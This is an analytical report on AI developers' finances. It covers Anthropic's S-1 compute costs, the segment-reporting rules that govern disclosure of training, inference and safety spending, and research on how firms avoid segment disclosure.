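Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from running AI models, and it has no large advertising business that would obscure its AI results. Sacra, working from the S-1 and its November amendment, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, with $26.3 billion (79%) from customers who pay by usage and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, so stricter enforcement would reduce its revenue.

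Costs are difficult to separate because Anthropic reports a single expense for computing and infrastructure, which covers both the machines that serve customers and those that train new models. That expense was $18.8 billion over the same nine months. Sacra warns that comparing it with revenue doesn't establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells.

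The accounts do set a floor. Even if Anthropic had used every dollar of computing to serve customers, it would have kept 43% of its revenue after paying for it. (This ignores other costs of sales, such as customer support and partners' fees.) The actual margin depends on how much of the computing served customers, and the possible answers are far apart:

| Share of computing that serves customers | Cost of serving ($ billion) | Margin after serving costs | Computing left for development ($ billion) |
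| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 7.5 | 77% | 11.3 |
| 70% | 13.2 | 60% | 5.6 |
| 100% | 18.8 | 43% | 0 |

The 40% and 70% figures are illustrative. In every row Anthropic has the same $14.4 billion left after all its computing, so a reader can't tell from its reported profit which figure is closer to the truth. The difference matters a lot to a regulator. At 40%, Anthropic spends twice as much on computing for development as at 70%, and any computing for safety research would come from that same budget. At 40%, it could also become very profitable by training less if investors lost patience. At 70%, it would save less by doing so, because most of its computing bill depends on how much customers use its models.

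One could try to work out the split from how the expense moves with revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, and Sacra gives the ratio of revenue to computing for the second quarter. The individual quarters follow from those:

| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing and infrastructure ($ billion) | Computing as a share of revenue |
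| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% |

If development spending had stayed level, the increase in computing costs from one quarter to the next would be the cost of serving the extra customers. Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and computing costs by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Between the second and third quarters, computing costs rose by 80 cents for each extra dollar. The same service probably did not become more than twice as expensive to provide in three months. Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. It also estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and it may also have done more training. Too many things changed at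 once for this method to isolate the cost of serving customers.

Topic 280 could require Anthropic to disclose training and inference costs separately, even if it has a single segment, provided that its chief operating decision maker (CODM) regularly receives them separately. The two costs total $18.8 billion, so both are very likely significant. A segment note with only the combined figure would imply that the CODM's regular reports neither separate the two costs nor make them easy to compute. That would be surprising at a company that sets prices by the token, and an SEC reviewer would have good reason to ask about it.

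The segment's profit figure would be of little use, though, because with a single segment it would probably be net income. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104.0 billion, but $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Amazon had the opposite distortion in the second quarter, when $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from its investment in Anthropic, raised its net income to $62.6 billion. AWS's operating income of $16.6 billion excludes that gain and is a much better guide to the cloud business.

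American standards also require every company to disclose its total research and development expense. If that total includes training, subtracting the research staff's pay would leave a rough figure for development computing. That figure depends on how the company allocates the cost of shared machines, which is hard to do even in good faith. A developer may use the same chips to serve customers during the day and train models at night, and it also has to decide where to charge the hours when they sit idle.

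The words "training" and "inference" also don't separate these costs cleanly. In much of modern training, a model attempts a huge number of problems and is rewarded for good attempts. Each attempt is technically inference, although no customer sees it. The same is true when a developer tests a new model or its own engineers use the model to write code. A company that reported all of this as inference would appear to spend far more on customers than it does. A regulator would do better to ask for computing costs by purpose, with separate figures for paying customers, free users and everything the company runs for itself.

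### What OpenAI and others spend

The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion that year and spent $34 billion. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion and its net loss was $60.4 billion. OpenAI has never published these accounts, but they are better evidence than a leaked run rate.

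OpenAI's accounts report cost of revenue separately, a distinction that Anthropic's computing line doesn't make. About 81% of that cost went to Microsoft, as did close to half of the whole $34 billion. But cost of revenue may cover more than running models, because it could include the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft. More than a billion people were also using ChatGPT each week by August 2026, most of them without paying, and a company can argue that serving them is a cost of sales or a form of marketing. Moving that expense from one line to the other would greatly change the gross margin without changing the operating loss.

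The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. On revenue of $13.07 billion, that would put serving costs at about $8.8 billion, roughly a quarter of everything OpenAI spent. The margin is well below Anthropic's 43% floor for 2026. OpenAI's many free users are one likely reason, but the two companies' figures cover different years, and "adjusted" means that OpenAI departed from the standard measure in some way. OpenAI lost about $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $5.7 billion, an operating margin of around minus 122%, according to another report from The Information cited by Augment.

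Epoch AI, also working from press reports, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments, other research and unreleased models. A regulator who asked companies only for the cost of their final training runs would therefore miss most of their development spending.

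If Anthropic divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024, 29% would serve customers, and its margin after serving costs would be 84%. That margin is probably too high, because OpenAI's 2024 revenue was a small fraction of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, and serving costs grow with sales, while research costs need not.

Zhipu, the Chinese start-up listed in Hong Kong, published something close to this split. Its prospectus gives revenue of about 190 million yuan for the first half of 2025 and a cost of sales of about half that. Research and development cost about 1.6 billion yuan, of which about 1.1 billion went on computing. Zhipu spent more than ten times as much on computing for development as on supplying its customers. Its revenue was less than a thousandth of Anthropic's, so the proportions don't carry over to Anthropic.

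## Looking for safety spending in company accounts

Most safety spending is part of model development spending, and companies disclose even less about it than about other development spending. No accounting standard defines it, and Topic 280 does not mention it. A company would have to publish a safety figure only if its internal reports already contained one in the right form.

### Why the rules leave it out

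Suppose the invented company's AI laboratory has a safety department that costs $250 million a year. The department sells nothing and gives its findings to the rest of the laboratory without charge. An operating segment must be able to earn revenue, so an auditor would almost certainly treat the department as a functional department, not a segment. That might change if it tested other developers' models for a fee.

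The chief operating decision maker (CODM) would also have to review the department's results regularly. The chief executive of a company with $280 billion in revenue probably approves one budget for the laboratory and lets its head divide the money.

The department would also be far too small. It has no revenue and, because it uses the company's shared chips, few assets of its own, so it could qualify only through its loss. The loss threshold at this company is $11.2 billion, about 45 times what the department costs.

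The company also spends money on safety outside the department. Engineers on the chatbot team build filters that block dangerous requests, and the filters run on the chatbot's servers, so the company records the cost under the chatbot. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the company probably counts their pay as general overhead. The company may never have added these costs together.

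The rule on significant segment expenses is a more promising route, because an expense doesn't need to earn revenue or pass a 10% test. It would force out a safety figure if four things were true:

- The company records safety as a separate category of cost.
- The CODM regularly receives the total, or could easily compute it from what he or she receives.
- The cost counts in the profit of a segment that the company reports.
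- The company judges the amount significant, and its auditor agrees.

Management has the most control over what the CODM receives. A safety total that the chief executive requests once, before a board meeting, doesn't trigger the rule, but one included in every quarterly report to the chief executive may. A company can track its safety spending carefully and not have to disclose it, as long as the figure never goes higher than the head of research.

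The part about easy computation could surprise some companies. If a chief executive receives the cost of computing every quarter, along with the percentage that went to safety, multiplying the two gives the cost of safety computing. The company would then have to publish that cost if it was significant, even though no internal report gave it in dollars.

### What the filings contain

Alphabet gives two expense lines each for Google Services and Google Cloud, one for employee compensation and one for everything else. Neither line separates out safety spending. The pay of safety researchers who work on Alphabet's general AI models probably falls under Alphabet-level activities, whose costs Alphabet doesn't charge to any segment. Its list of those activities doesn't mention safety. The significant expense rule doesn't cover unallocated costs, so Alphabet wouldn't have to publish that part of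 its safety spending even if Sundar Pichai received a monthly report on it.

Microsoft charges its shared AI costs to its segments, so its safety costs probably count in segment profit. But its segment note for fiscal 2026 divides each segment's costs only into cost of revenue and operating expenses. The pay of a team that tests models for Microsoft would be included in operating expenses, along with marketing.

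SpaceX reports AI as a segment, which should make it the easiest of the large groups to examine. But the segment also includes the social network X, so even a line called "safety" could be mostly the cost of removing illegal posts. A search for "safety" in SpaceX's filings would probably also return many passages about rockets.

Anthropic says the most about safety. The cover of its prospectus describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, but this duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Anthropic also publishes a yearly report on its progress toward this purpose. In the 2026 *Public Benefit Report*, its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work" (Anthropic, 2026). By "accounting" she means evidence of progress, such as the security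 flaws Anthropic's models have helped to find.

If Anthropic has only one segment, all its safety costs count in that segment's profit, and only the other three conditions matter. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes two relevant passages from the S-1, where Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and says it plans and assesses that pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". If the CODM also receives the figures only as a total, Anthropic has no duty to disclose what it spends on safety computing. Managing computing as one pool would also explain a segment note that didn't separate training from inference.

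The S-1 does put an upper limit on the share of Anthropic's computing spending that went to serving paying customers. According to Gan, that limit was 38% in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. Serving those customers therefore cost no more than about $2.4 billion in that half-year, on revenue of about $16 billion. The other $6.5 billion or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users, including any computing for safety research.

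Some safety costs would never appear as an expense. Anthropic told investors that it has delayed releases and initially limited the availability of some models so that its safety measures could keep up. A company loses sales when it delays a model, and accounts don't record lost sales. These lost sales could become the largest safety cost if developers agreed to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators in, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

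### What counts as safety

Safety spending is whatever a developer spends mainly to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system could do, and most disagreements are about the word "mainly". The following example is invented. A laboratory spends $10 billion a year, including five items that somebody might call safety:

| Item (invented figures) | Spending ($ million) | Share of the $10 billion | In the narrow count? | In the broad count? |
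| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability research (working out how a model reaches its answers) | 100 | 1.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 150 | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Training that makes a model both more useful and less harmful | 600 | 6.0% | No | Yes |
| Filters against misuse | 250 | 2.5% | No | Yes |
| Security of model weights | 200 | 2.0% | No | Yes |
| Total, narrow count | 250 | 2.5% | | |
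| Total, broad count | 1,300 | 13.0% | | |

The laboratory could advertise 13% and a critic could reply that the true figure is 2.5%, and neither would have to invent a number.

There is a strong case for counting misuse filters as safety spending, since their only purpose is to block harmful requests. Adding them to the narrow count gives 5%. But filtering is also a running cost of the product, and that cost grows with sales. A laboratory that doubled its customers would double its filtering costs without doing any new safety work.

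Security spending is harder to classify. A criminal who stole the model's weights could run it without its filters, which is a safety problem. But the weights are also the company's most valuable property, and the company would protect them even if they were harmless. Counting security spending as well gives 7%.

The $600 million of training accounts for most of the gap between the two totals, 6 of the 10.5 percentage points. A single training run may teach a model both to follow instructions better and to refuse dangerous ones, and invoices and chip logs can't show how much of the cost belongs to each. Counting half of the $600 million as safety spending would bring the total to 10%, but the choice of half would be arbitrary.

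People who want to limit how fast AI develops have recently had to solve nearly the same problem, because a limit on capability research needs a rule for what isn't capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish how they divide their computing. They would count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They would put misuse filters in a separate category and classify other research that barely affects capabilities as "non-capabilities R&D".

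Under that rule, the laboratory's $600 million of training would not count as safety. Some of the interpretability work might not either, because understanding a model can suggest better ways to train it. If none of the interpretability work counted, only the tests would be left in the narrow count, at 1.5%. The proposal would capture little security spending, because it measures chip time and most security spending goes to staff. Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think this matters little as long as companies can't hide much capability research in the other categories.

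Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies adjust or reframe their activities to escape it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They point out that calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would meet all their requirements. Their own definition is narrower, so that companies can still use computing for safety, but they would still rather misclassify some safety work as capability research than the reverse.

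That bias suits a limit on capability research, where missing a project defeats the purpose, better than it suits a measure of safety spending. A laboratory that made its models much less harmful during ordinary training would get no credit, while one that ran a separate, less effective safety project would. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by asking for the five items separately and letting readers calculate the total. The dispute over the $600 million would continue, but everyone would know the amount.

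### OpenAI's pledge

The best-known number in this field is from OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power over four years to its team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune's sources said that the team never got its share and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

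The pledge would have been hard to check even with good accounts, because its base was the computing OpenAI had secured by one date. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year after that, it would have used 15 times its first year's capacity over the four years (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). If the team held a fifth of the original capacity throughout, it would have received about 5% of the total. If OpenAI meant a fifth of one year's capacity, spread over the four years, the team's share would have been a little over 1%. Many readers thought the pledge meant that a fifth of OpenAI's computing would go to safety.

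A stock market listing alone would not have made OpenAI reveal the shortfall under segment rules. OpenAI would have had to disclose the team's computing cost only if its chief executive regularly received that figure and the company judged it significant. The cost is unlikely to be judged significant if the team gets very little computing.

Even 20% is less than some researchers have asked for. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

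### Estimates of what developers spend

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of its safety computing outside its accounts. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for the public to follow, including how a developer divides its computing. Safety took about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, and research led by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

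The 6% covers one week, and Gan notes that it depends on best-effort labels. A large training run starting a week later could have lowered the share without any change to safety projects. Gan takes other computing figures from the S-1 but this one from the September post, which suggests that the S-1 doesn't include it.

Still, the 6% allows a rough estimate in dollars. If it held for the whole first half of 2026 and applied to all of the $6.5 billion in computing that Anthropic didn't spend on paying customers, safety computing cost about $390 million, or about 4% of Anthropic's total computing bill and 2% of its revenue. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of the $6.5 billion served free users. Anthropic could therefore argue that the amount isn't significant. But Topic 280 also requires a company to consider how important an expense is, and it would be awkward for a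 company founded to make AI safe to call its safety spending unimportant.

That estimate leaves out staff, who may matter more than computing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same post, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so its share of computing doesn't directly show the company's total effort on safety. Outsiders can't easily estimate the staff costs of safety work. Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu), into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. It has no safety category, and it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

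Headcounts are scarce and also depend on how safety work is defined. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI had well over a thousand employees by then. Kokotajlo's count left out people who worked on filters, security or ordinary product safety, whom OpenAI would presumably have included.

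A blogger counted publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. The blogger concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from its output in 2023, but also suggested that its share might have fallen because the people who build its products had started to publish more. The method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's research, so it mainly shows what each company chooses to publicise.

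### What more safety computing might buy

None of these estimates shows how much safety a developer gets for its money. Gan attempts to model this for one laboratory, which initially gives 50% of its chips to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its number of chips doubles every six months, and at full speed it needs 18 months to get from automated programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator chooses the division of chips that minimizes the chance of humans permanently losing control over AI, while keeping customers' losses within a budget and delaying no step by more than 12 months.

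Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger from then on. Gan assumes that half of this learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example from watching how customers use the models, and that the other half has diminishing returns. If *s* is the share of computing that goes to safety:

**Speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%)**

The speed is 1 at the starting share of 5%. Doubling the share to 10% raises the speed by only about a fifth, and nearly tripling the share to 14.8% raises the speed by 36%.

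That last increase is the most that customers can pay for under Gan's main budget if the share stays constant. It cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early, while chips are few and models are weak, cuts it to 51% at the same cost to customers. Early work helps more because the knowledge it produces protects against everything later. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, early safety work cuts it to 14%.

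Gan mainly asks whether the extra computing should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays better models for customers. Taking it from customers is better if more than about 64% of all computing could serve them once the development period ends, and below that level capability research should contribute too. The case for cutting capability research is stronger when the laboratory already uses much of its computing for it. At the main budget, once capability research takes more than about 64% of computing, the balance favours cutting it however much computing customers could use. Gan argues that Anthropic's accounts for 2026 put it above that level, but cautions that the 73% not spent on paying customers includes free users and internal work.

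These percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the figure at 40% if developers had to make a case that their models were safe. Gan treated that 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and fitted the productivity of safety research to it. Any model built that way will give safety work a high value. When Gan assumes that safety research is a tenth as productive, it is cheaper to take the computing from customers even if they could never have used the freed chips.

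Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, including some in which it also speeds up capability research. The most useful result for a regulator is that, if it has to fix the shares in advance, not knowing whether safety work speeds up capability research can raise catastrophe risk by up to 5.9 percentage points under the main budget. Knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce that worst case. So it matters a great deal whether the laboratory's $600 million of mixed training belongs under safety, even in a model that takes the value of safety computing for granted.

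### Whether spending measures safety

Spending is easy to compare and hard to fake completely. Auditors already check whether a company spent the money it says it spent, and chips leave logs. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic makes this argument for computing, which it calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking. Safety results are harder to compare and verify. A developer can report that its model passed every safety test, but the developer often wrote the tests, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that safety work prevented.

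Spending can also reveal a change before results do. If a company cuts its safety team in half, its models will be the same the next day and may look just as safe for a year. OpenAI's safety team was short of computing power for months before the public heard about it, and a quarterly figure might have shown the shortage sooner.

But the amount spent is a very poor measure of what the money achieved. One interpretability project that costs $5 million might explain a dangerous behaviour that $100 million of testing only detects. A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to run its misuse filters will report less safety spending without being less safe. If Anthropic's delayed releases reduced risk, they did so without adding to any safety budget.

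A published figure would also tempt managers with a target to meet to relabel other spending as safety. The invented laboratory could raise its safety share from 2.5% to 13% by renaming three budgets. Dean and Larsen expect companies to misclassify some capability research even without lying outright, and propose that developers describe about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects in each disclosure. With extra checks, they think auditors could keep the error to around 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead them. That may be accurate enough for limiting capability research, which uses most of a developer's computing. But if they mean 6% of all computing, the error could be larger than everything Anthropic reported for safety.

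The objections are much weaker when a regulator follows one company over time and holds it to one definition. If Anthropic's 6% fell to 2% over a year under the same definition, that would be a good reason to ask what had happened to the safety projects. A gap between 6% at Anthropic and 13% at a rival might only mean that the rival counts its training runs as safety spending.

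## How firms avoid segment disclosure and what the studies show

Many of the figures missing from AI companies' segment notes have an innocent explanation. A company may never have added up what it spends on safety, or its chief executive may not see capital expenditure by segment. But a company that wanted to withhold a figure could arrange its internal reports so that the note omitted it too, and a reader would struggle to tell whether the omission was deliberate. Nothing public shows that any AI company has done this, but accounting researchers have looked for the practice at other companies for more than 25 years and have found a fair amount of it.

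### Seven ways to disclose less

The simplest way to avoid segment disclosure is to claim a single segment. An AI developer might sell a chatbot, a coding tool and access to its models, make a different manager responsible for the profit of each, and still report that its chief executive runs everything as one business. RSM points out that the segment note should describe the business the same way as the company's website and investor presentations, so a mismatch is the sign to look for. Early research by Ettredge, Kwon and Smith found that 14% of firms reported segments on a different basis from the one in the introduction to their own annual reports (cited in Berger and Hann, 2003, *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*).

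A company can also name a chief operating decision maker (CODM) who sees only combined figures. If an AI company's chief executive receives costs by product but an executive committee receives a one-page summary, naming the committee as CODM would keep the product costs out of the accounts. A committee is sometimes the right choice, but about 86% of Fortune 500 filers name the chief executive, according to Deloitte's *A Roadmap to Segment Reporting*, so a different choice is worth questioning. A company's explanation for disclosing no significant expenses can also be a warning sign. The advisory firm Stout gives the example of a CODM who receives only budgeted or forecast expenses, which would be odd at a company whose chief executive approves billions of dollars of computing each quarter.

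A company can also avoid disclosing an expense by no longer reporting it separately to the CODM. If its chief executive receives training and inference costs as separate lines, the company could start sending the split to the head of research instead and give the chief executive one total. The two lines would then disappear from the note. They would also disappear from the earlier years in the new filing, because a company that changes which significant expenses it identifies must normally restate the prior periods it presents, according to KPMG's *Segment reporting (post-ASU 2023-07)* (2025). A reader would therefore have to compare the new report with the old one to notice the change.

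Combining unlike units is harder to hide because a company has to disclose whether it has merged operating segments. A cloud company might merge a fast-growing business that runs AI models with an older one that stores data, and argue that both sell computing to the same customers. But if the table of revenue by product reveals that one product's sales doubled while the other's barely moved, the company will have trouble showing that the two have similar long-term economics.

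A company can remove a segment from its accounts by moving costs into unallocated lines. If the invented company left the $5 billion of depreciation on its AI laboratory's chips at group level, the laboratory's loss would fall from $15 billion to $10 billion, below the $11.2 billion threshold, although its spending had not changed. (If the company had reported the laboratory before, the safeguard for segments of continuing significance might still keep it in the accounts.) Outsiders would see unallocated costs growing much faster than headquarters costs plausibly could. Lail, Thomas and Winterbotham (2014), in *Classification shifting using the "corporate/other" segment*, found evidence across companies that managers do shift expenses this way.

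Companies can also redraw their segments. If the invented company merged its laboratory with its cloud unit, the laboratory's loss would no longer be reported separately and would show up only as a smaller cloud profit. The company would restate the years in its new annual report, normally three, but earlier years would not match them. Changing the definition of segment profit disrupts the history more, because KPMG's guide doesn't list restatement among the requirements in that case. If the invented company began to judge its cloud unit on profit before depreciation, the unit's profit would rise from $20 billion to $31 billion. The company would have to disclose the effect of the change in its annual report, but not in a quarterly one.

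Researchers often use commercial databases that match segments by name or by an internal code, and Liu, Cheng and Lai (2026) warn in *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* that small changes in labels can split one segment's record into two. Software that matches exact names would treat SpaceX's renamed AI segment as one segment closing and another opening. Reorganisations and new names are also normal at a growing company. They become suspicious mainly when nobody's responsibilities seem to change and they happen often or just before a unit's results would have looked bad.

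The last method is to leave a large amount in other segment items, as the invented company did with $18 billion of its cloud unit's costs. An AI company could do the same with a segment whose main cost is computing, and describe the remainder as "infrastructure, professional services and other costs", which would meet the requirement to say what the item contains. The remainder is a warning sign if it is larger than any expense the company itemises, or if it contains the cost that matters most to the business.

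### What the 1997 standard brought to light

When companies adopted Statement 131 in the late 1990s, they had to apply the new rules to the last year they had reported under the 1976 rules. This gave researchers an unusually good test, because they could compare two sets of segments for the same company in the same year. If a segment appeared only in the restated set, the company had left it out of its original report.

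Herrmann and Thomas (2000) compared the two sets at 100 large companies and found that about two-thirds changed how they defined their segments. The other third had apparently already been reporting along internal lines. Berger and Hann collected the restated figures by hand for 2,999 companies. The number with more than one segment rose from 664 to 1,207, or from 22% to 40%. IBM went from one segment to seven. At most 2% of companies reported fewer segments than before.

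Roughly a quarter of the companies that had claimed a single business had several, according to their own internal reports. Not all of them had been hiding something, since the old rules allowed very broad definitions of an industry. Ettredge (2006), in *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits*, found that profits varied more between a company's segments after the rules changed, so the earlier reports had made the businesses look more alike than they were.

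Berger and Hann then tested whether outsiders already knew the new segment information. Using industry growth rates, they built two forecasts of each company's earnings, one from the old segments and one from the new. Analysts' forecasts had partly reflected the new information before its release, presumably because analysts talk to companies. But analysts' errors still fell after the release at companies whose segments changed. An investor who had the new data a year early could have traded on it profitably, and investors had been least aware of the bad news.

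Some companies had been using money from one business to support another, and the new segments made these transfers visible. The study's most interesting result for a regulator is that the larger the increase in the transfers a company had to report, the more it cut its actual transfers in the year before its first report under the new rules. Having to publish the figures seems to have changed what managers did with the money. A rule that showed how much advertising pays for AI could have a similar effect, and might reduce safety spending along with the rest of the laboratory's budget.

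### Rivals or shareholders

Researchers have two main explanations for why managers hide segments. The first, which economists call proprietary cost, is that managers may hide a company's most profitable segments so that rivals don't enter the market and customers don't ask for lower prices. The second, called agency cost, is that managers may hide the weakest segments to protect themselves, because shareholders could ask why a unit that depends on another unit's profits still exists.

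Botosan and Stanford (2005) studied companies that had reported a single segment under the old rules and several under the new ones. They concluded that the companies had been hiding profitable segments that operated in less competitive industries than their main business, and found no sign that they had been masking poor results. Hiding these segments made the companies look as if they were doing worse than their competitors when they weren't.

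Berger and Hann (2007) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same change in the rules. They estimated how far each segment's profit was from its industry's norm, then compared the segments companies had withheld with those they had disclosed. The results supported the idea that managers hide low-profit segments when they have something to fear from closer scrutiny. The evidence that managers hide high profits from rivals was mixed.

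In *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) had better data than either earlier study because they used confidential records that the US Census Bureau collects from individual plants. They grouped each company's plants by industry, treated each group as a segment the company could have reported, and checked whether the company reported it separately or combined it with a larger segment. Companies were more likely to combine a group when disclosing it would have helped competitors or exposed managers to scrutiny, and when the rules left them more room. Both motives mattered among companies that published several segments, but the researchers found no evidence that managers were protecting themselves at companies that published only one.

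This may partly explain why the earlier studies disagree. Botosan and Stanford examined only companies that had claimed a single segment, the group in which Bens, Berger and Monahan did not find managers protecting themselves. But the studies also measured competition and profitability in different ways, so the explanation isn't conclusive.

None of these samples contains an AI developer, so applying them takes some guesswork. The rivalry explanation fits a company such as Anthropic better. Its training and inference costs would show competitors how low it could cut prices and how much it was spending on the next model, and large customers would use its margins in negotiations. The FASB accepted part of this argument in 1997, when it dropped a requirement to disclose research and development by segment. Cheng and Wang's *Hidden Figures* describes that decision as one of the board's responses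 to companies' worries about competitors. Research and development is probably the most revealing figure for an AI laboratory, and until the 2023 amendment the rules let a company leave it out of the segment note.

Theory also gives a reason to expect secrecy. Economists often argue that companies can't stay silent for long, because investors assume the worst about a company that says nothing, so every company with better news than that has a reason to disclose it. *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm*, a paper in *Management Science*, shows that this argument holds for the company as a whole but not for each segment. If the segments are similar enough, a company that wants secrecy can publish the total and withhold the segment figures. Subscriptions and paid access to the same model could well be that similar, but an advertising business and a loss-making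 laboratory are not.

Managers' self-interest fits the big diversified groups better. A laboratory that loses $15 billion a year inside a company that earns $97 billion is a textbook case of one business subsidizing another. But executives at these companies don't seem ashamed of AI spending. They announce it on investor calls, and Meta has for years published the results of Reality Labs, which lost about $19 billion in 2025. Shareholders also can't vote out Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, who control their companies' votes, so neither has much to fear from a bad segment result. Executives would have a much stronger motive to hide the losses if investors lost patience with AI.

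A rival would learn little of commercial value from knowing that a competitor uses 4% of its computing for safety, and Anthropic has already published a figure of this kind. A company that refused to disclose its figure would more likely be avoiding embarrassment in front of regulators, employees and the public. The segment studies consider only competitors and shareholders.

### What companies left out afterwards

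The 1997 standard got companies to report more segments, but it was less successful at getting them to disclose figures for each one. Cheng and Wang studied American listed companies that reported several business segments between 2000 and 2020. They checked for 17 items that the standard requires, nearly all of them only if the CODM regularly reviews or receives them. They excluded cases where an item was missing because the company didn't have it. Companies typically disclosed eight of the 17 items for each segment.

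| Item | Required if the CODM regularly gets it? | How often companies omitted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total assets | Yes | 20.5% |
| Depreciation | Yes | 22.4% |
| Capital expenditure | Yes | 30.7% |
| Special items | Yes | 57.2% |
| Cost of goods sold | No, before 2023 | 71.5% |
| Selling and administrative expenses | No, before 2023 | 87.3% |
| Total costs | No, before 2023 | 88.0% |

Four of the six large AI spenders (Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) do not report capital expenditure by segment. That is about twice the rate in the table, though six companies are too few to prove anything.

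An omission isn't a breach if the CODM never receives the figure, so Cheng and Wang looked for indirect evidence in share prices. They matched each multi-segment company with a portfolio of companies that each operate in only one of its industries. Industry news should move both prices, and if the company discloses enough, its price should keep up with the portfolio's. The share prices of the companies that omitted the most items lagged. Among these companies, buying those whose portfolios had recently risen most and betting against those whose portfolios had risen least earned an abnormal return of about 1.06% a month, or 13.5% a year.

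The lag disappeared at companies with able managers, strong boards and little to lose from competitors. Cheng and Wang conclude that the management approach works when companies apply it honestly and competently. At other companies, managers either weren't reviewing the figures that matter or were arranging not to receive them. The FASB reorganised its rulebook in 2009 to make the requirements clearer, and afterwards the companies with the most to protect from rivals omitted fewer items. This suggests that at least some firms had been arranging not to receive the figures, because clearer wording should have made little difference if they simply hadn't had them.

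The omission rates may be somewhat too high because Cheng and Wang took their data from Compustat, a commercial database in which Liu and colleagues found gaps. It had no 2017 segment record for the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, although the company's annual report contains one. Liu and colleagues say it also typically drops detail below the segment level, such as Adobe's split of its Digital Media business into Creative Cloud and Document Cloud. They propose using language models to extract the figures directly from the filings. Anyone tracking AI companies should also work from the filings, which are few enough to read.

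### The first years of the expense rule

Christine Botosan, who co-wrote the 2005 study of hidden segments, was the only one of the FASB's seven members to vote against ASU 2023-07, the amendment on segment expenses. She wrote that the rule's structure would "allow for too much discretion by a public entity to manage reporting outcomes" (Lugo, 2023, *FASB Publishes New Segment Expense Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*). According to Cheng and Wang, she also noted that some companies might tailor the reports they give the CODM to get the disclosure they want. She would have preferred to require disclosure of every expense that the CODM regularly receives, whether or not it is significant.

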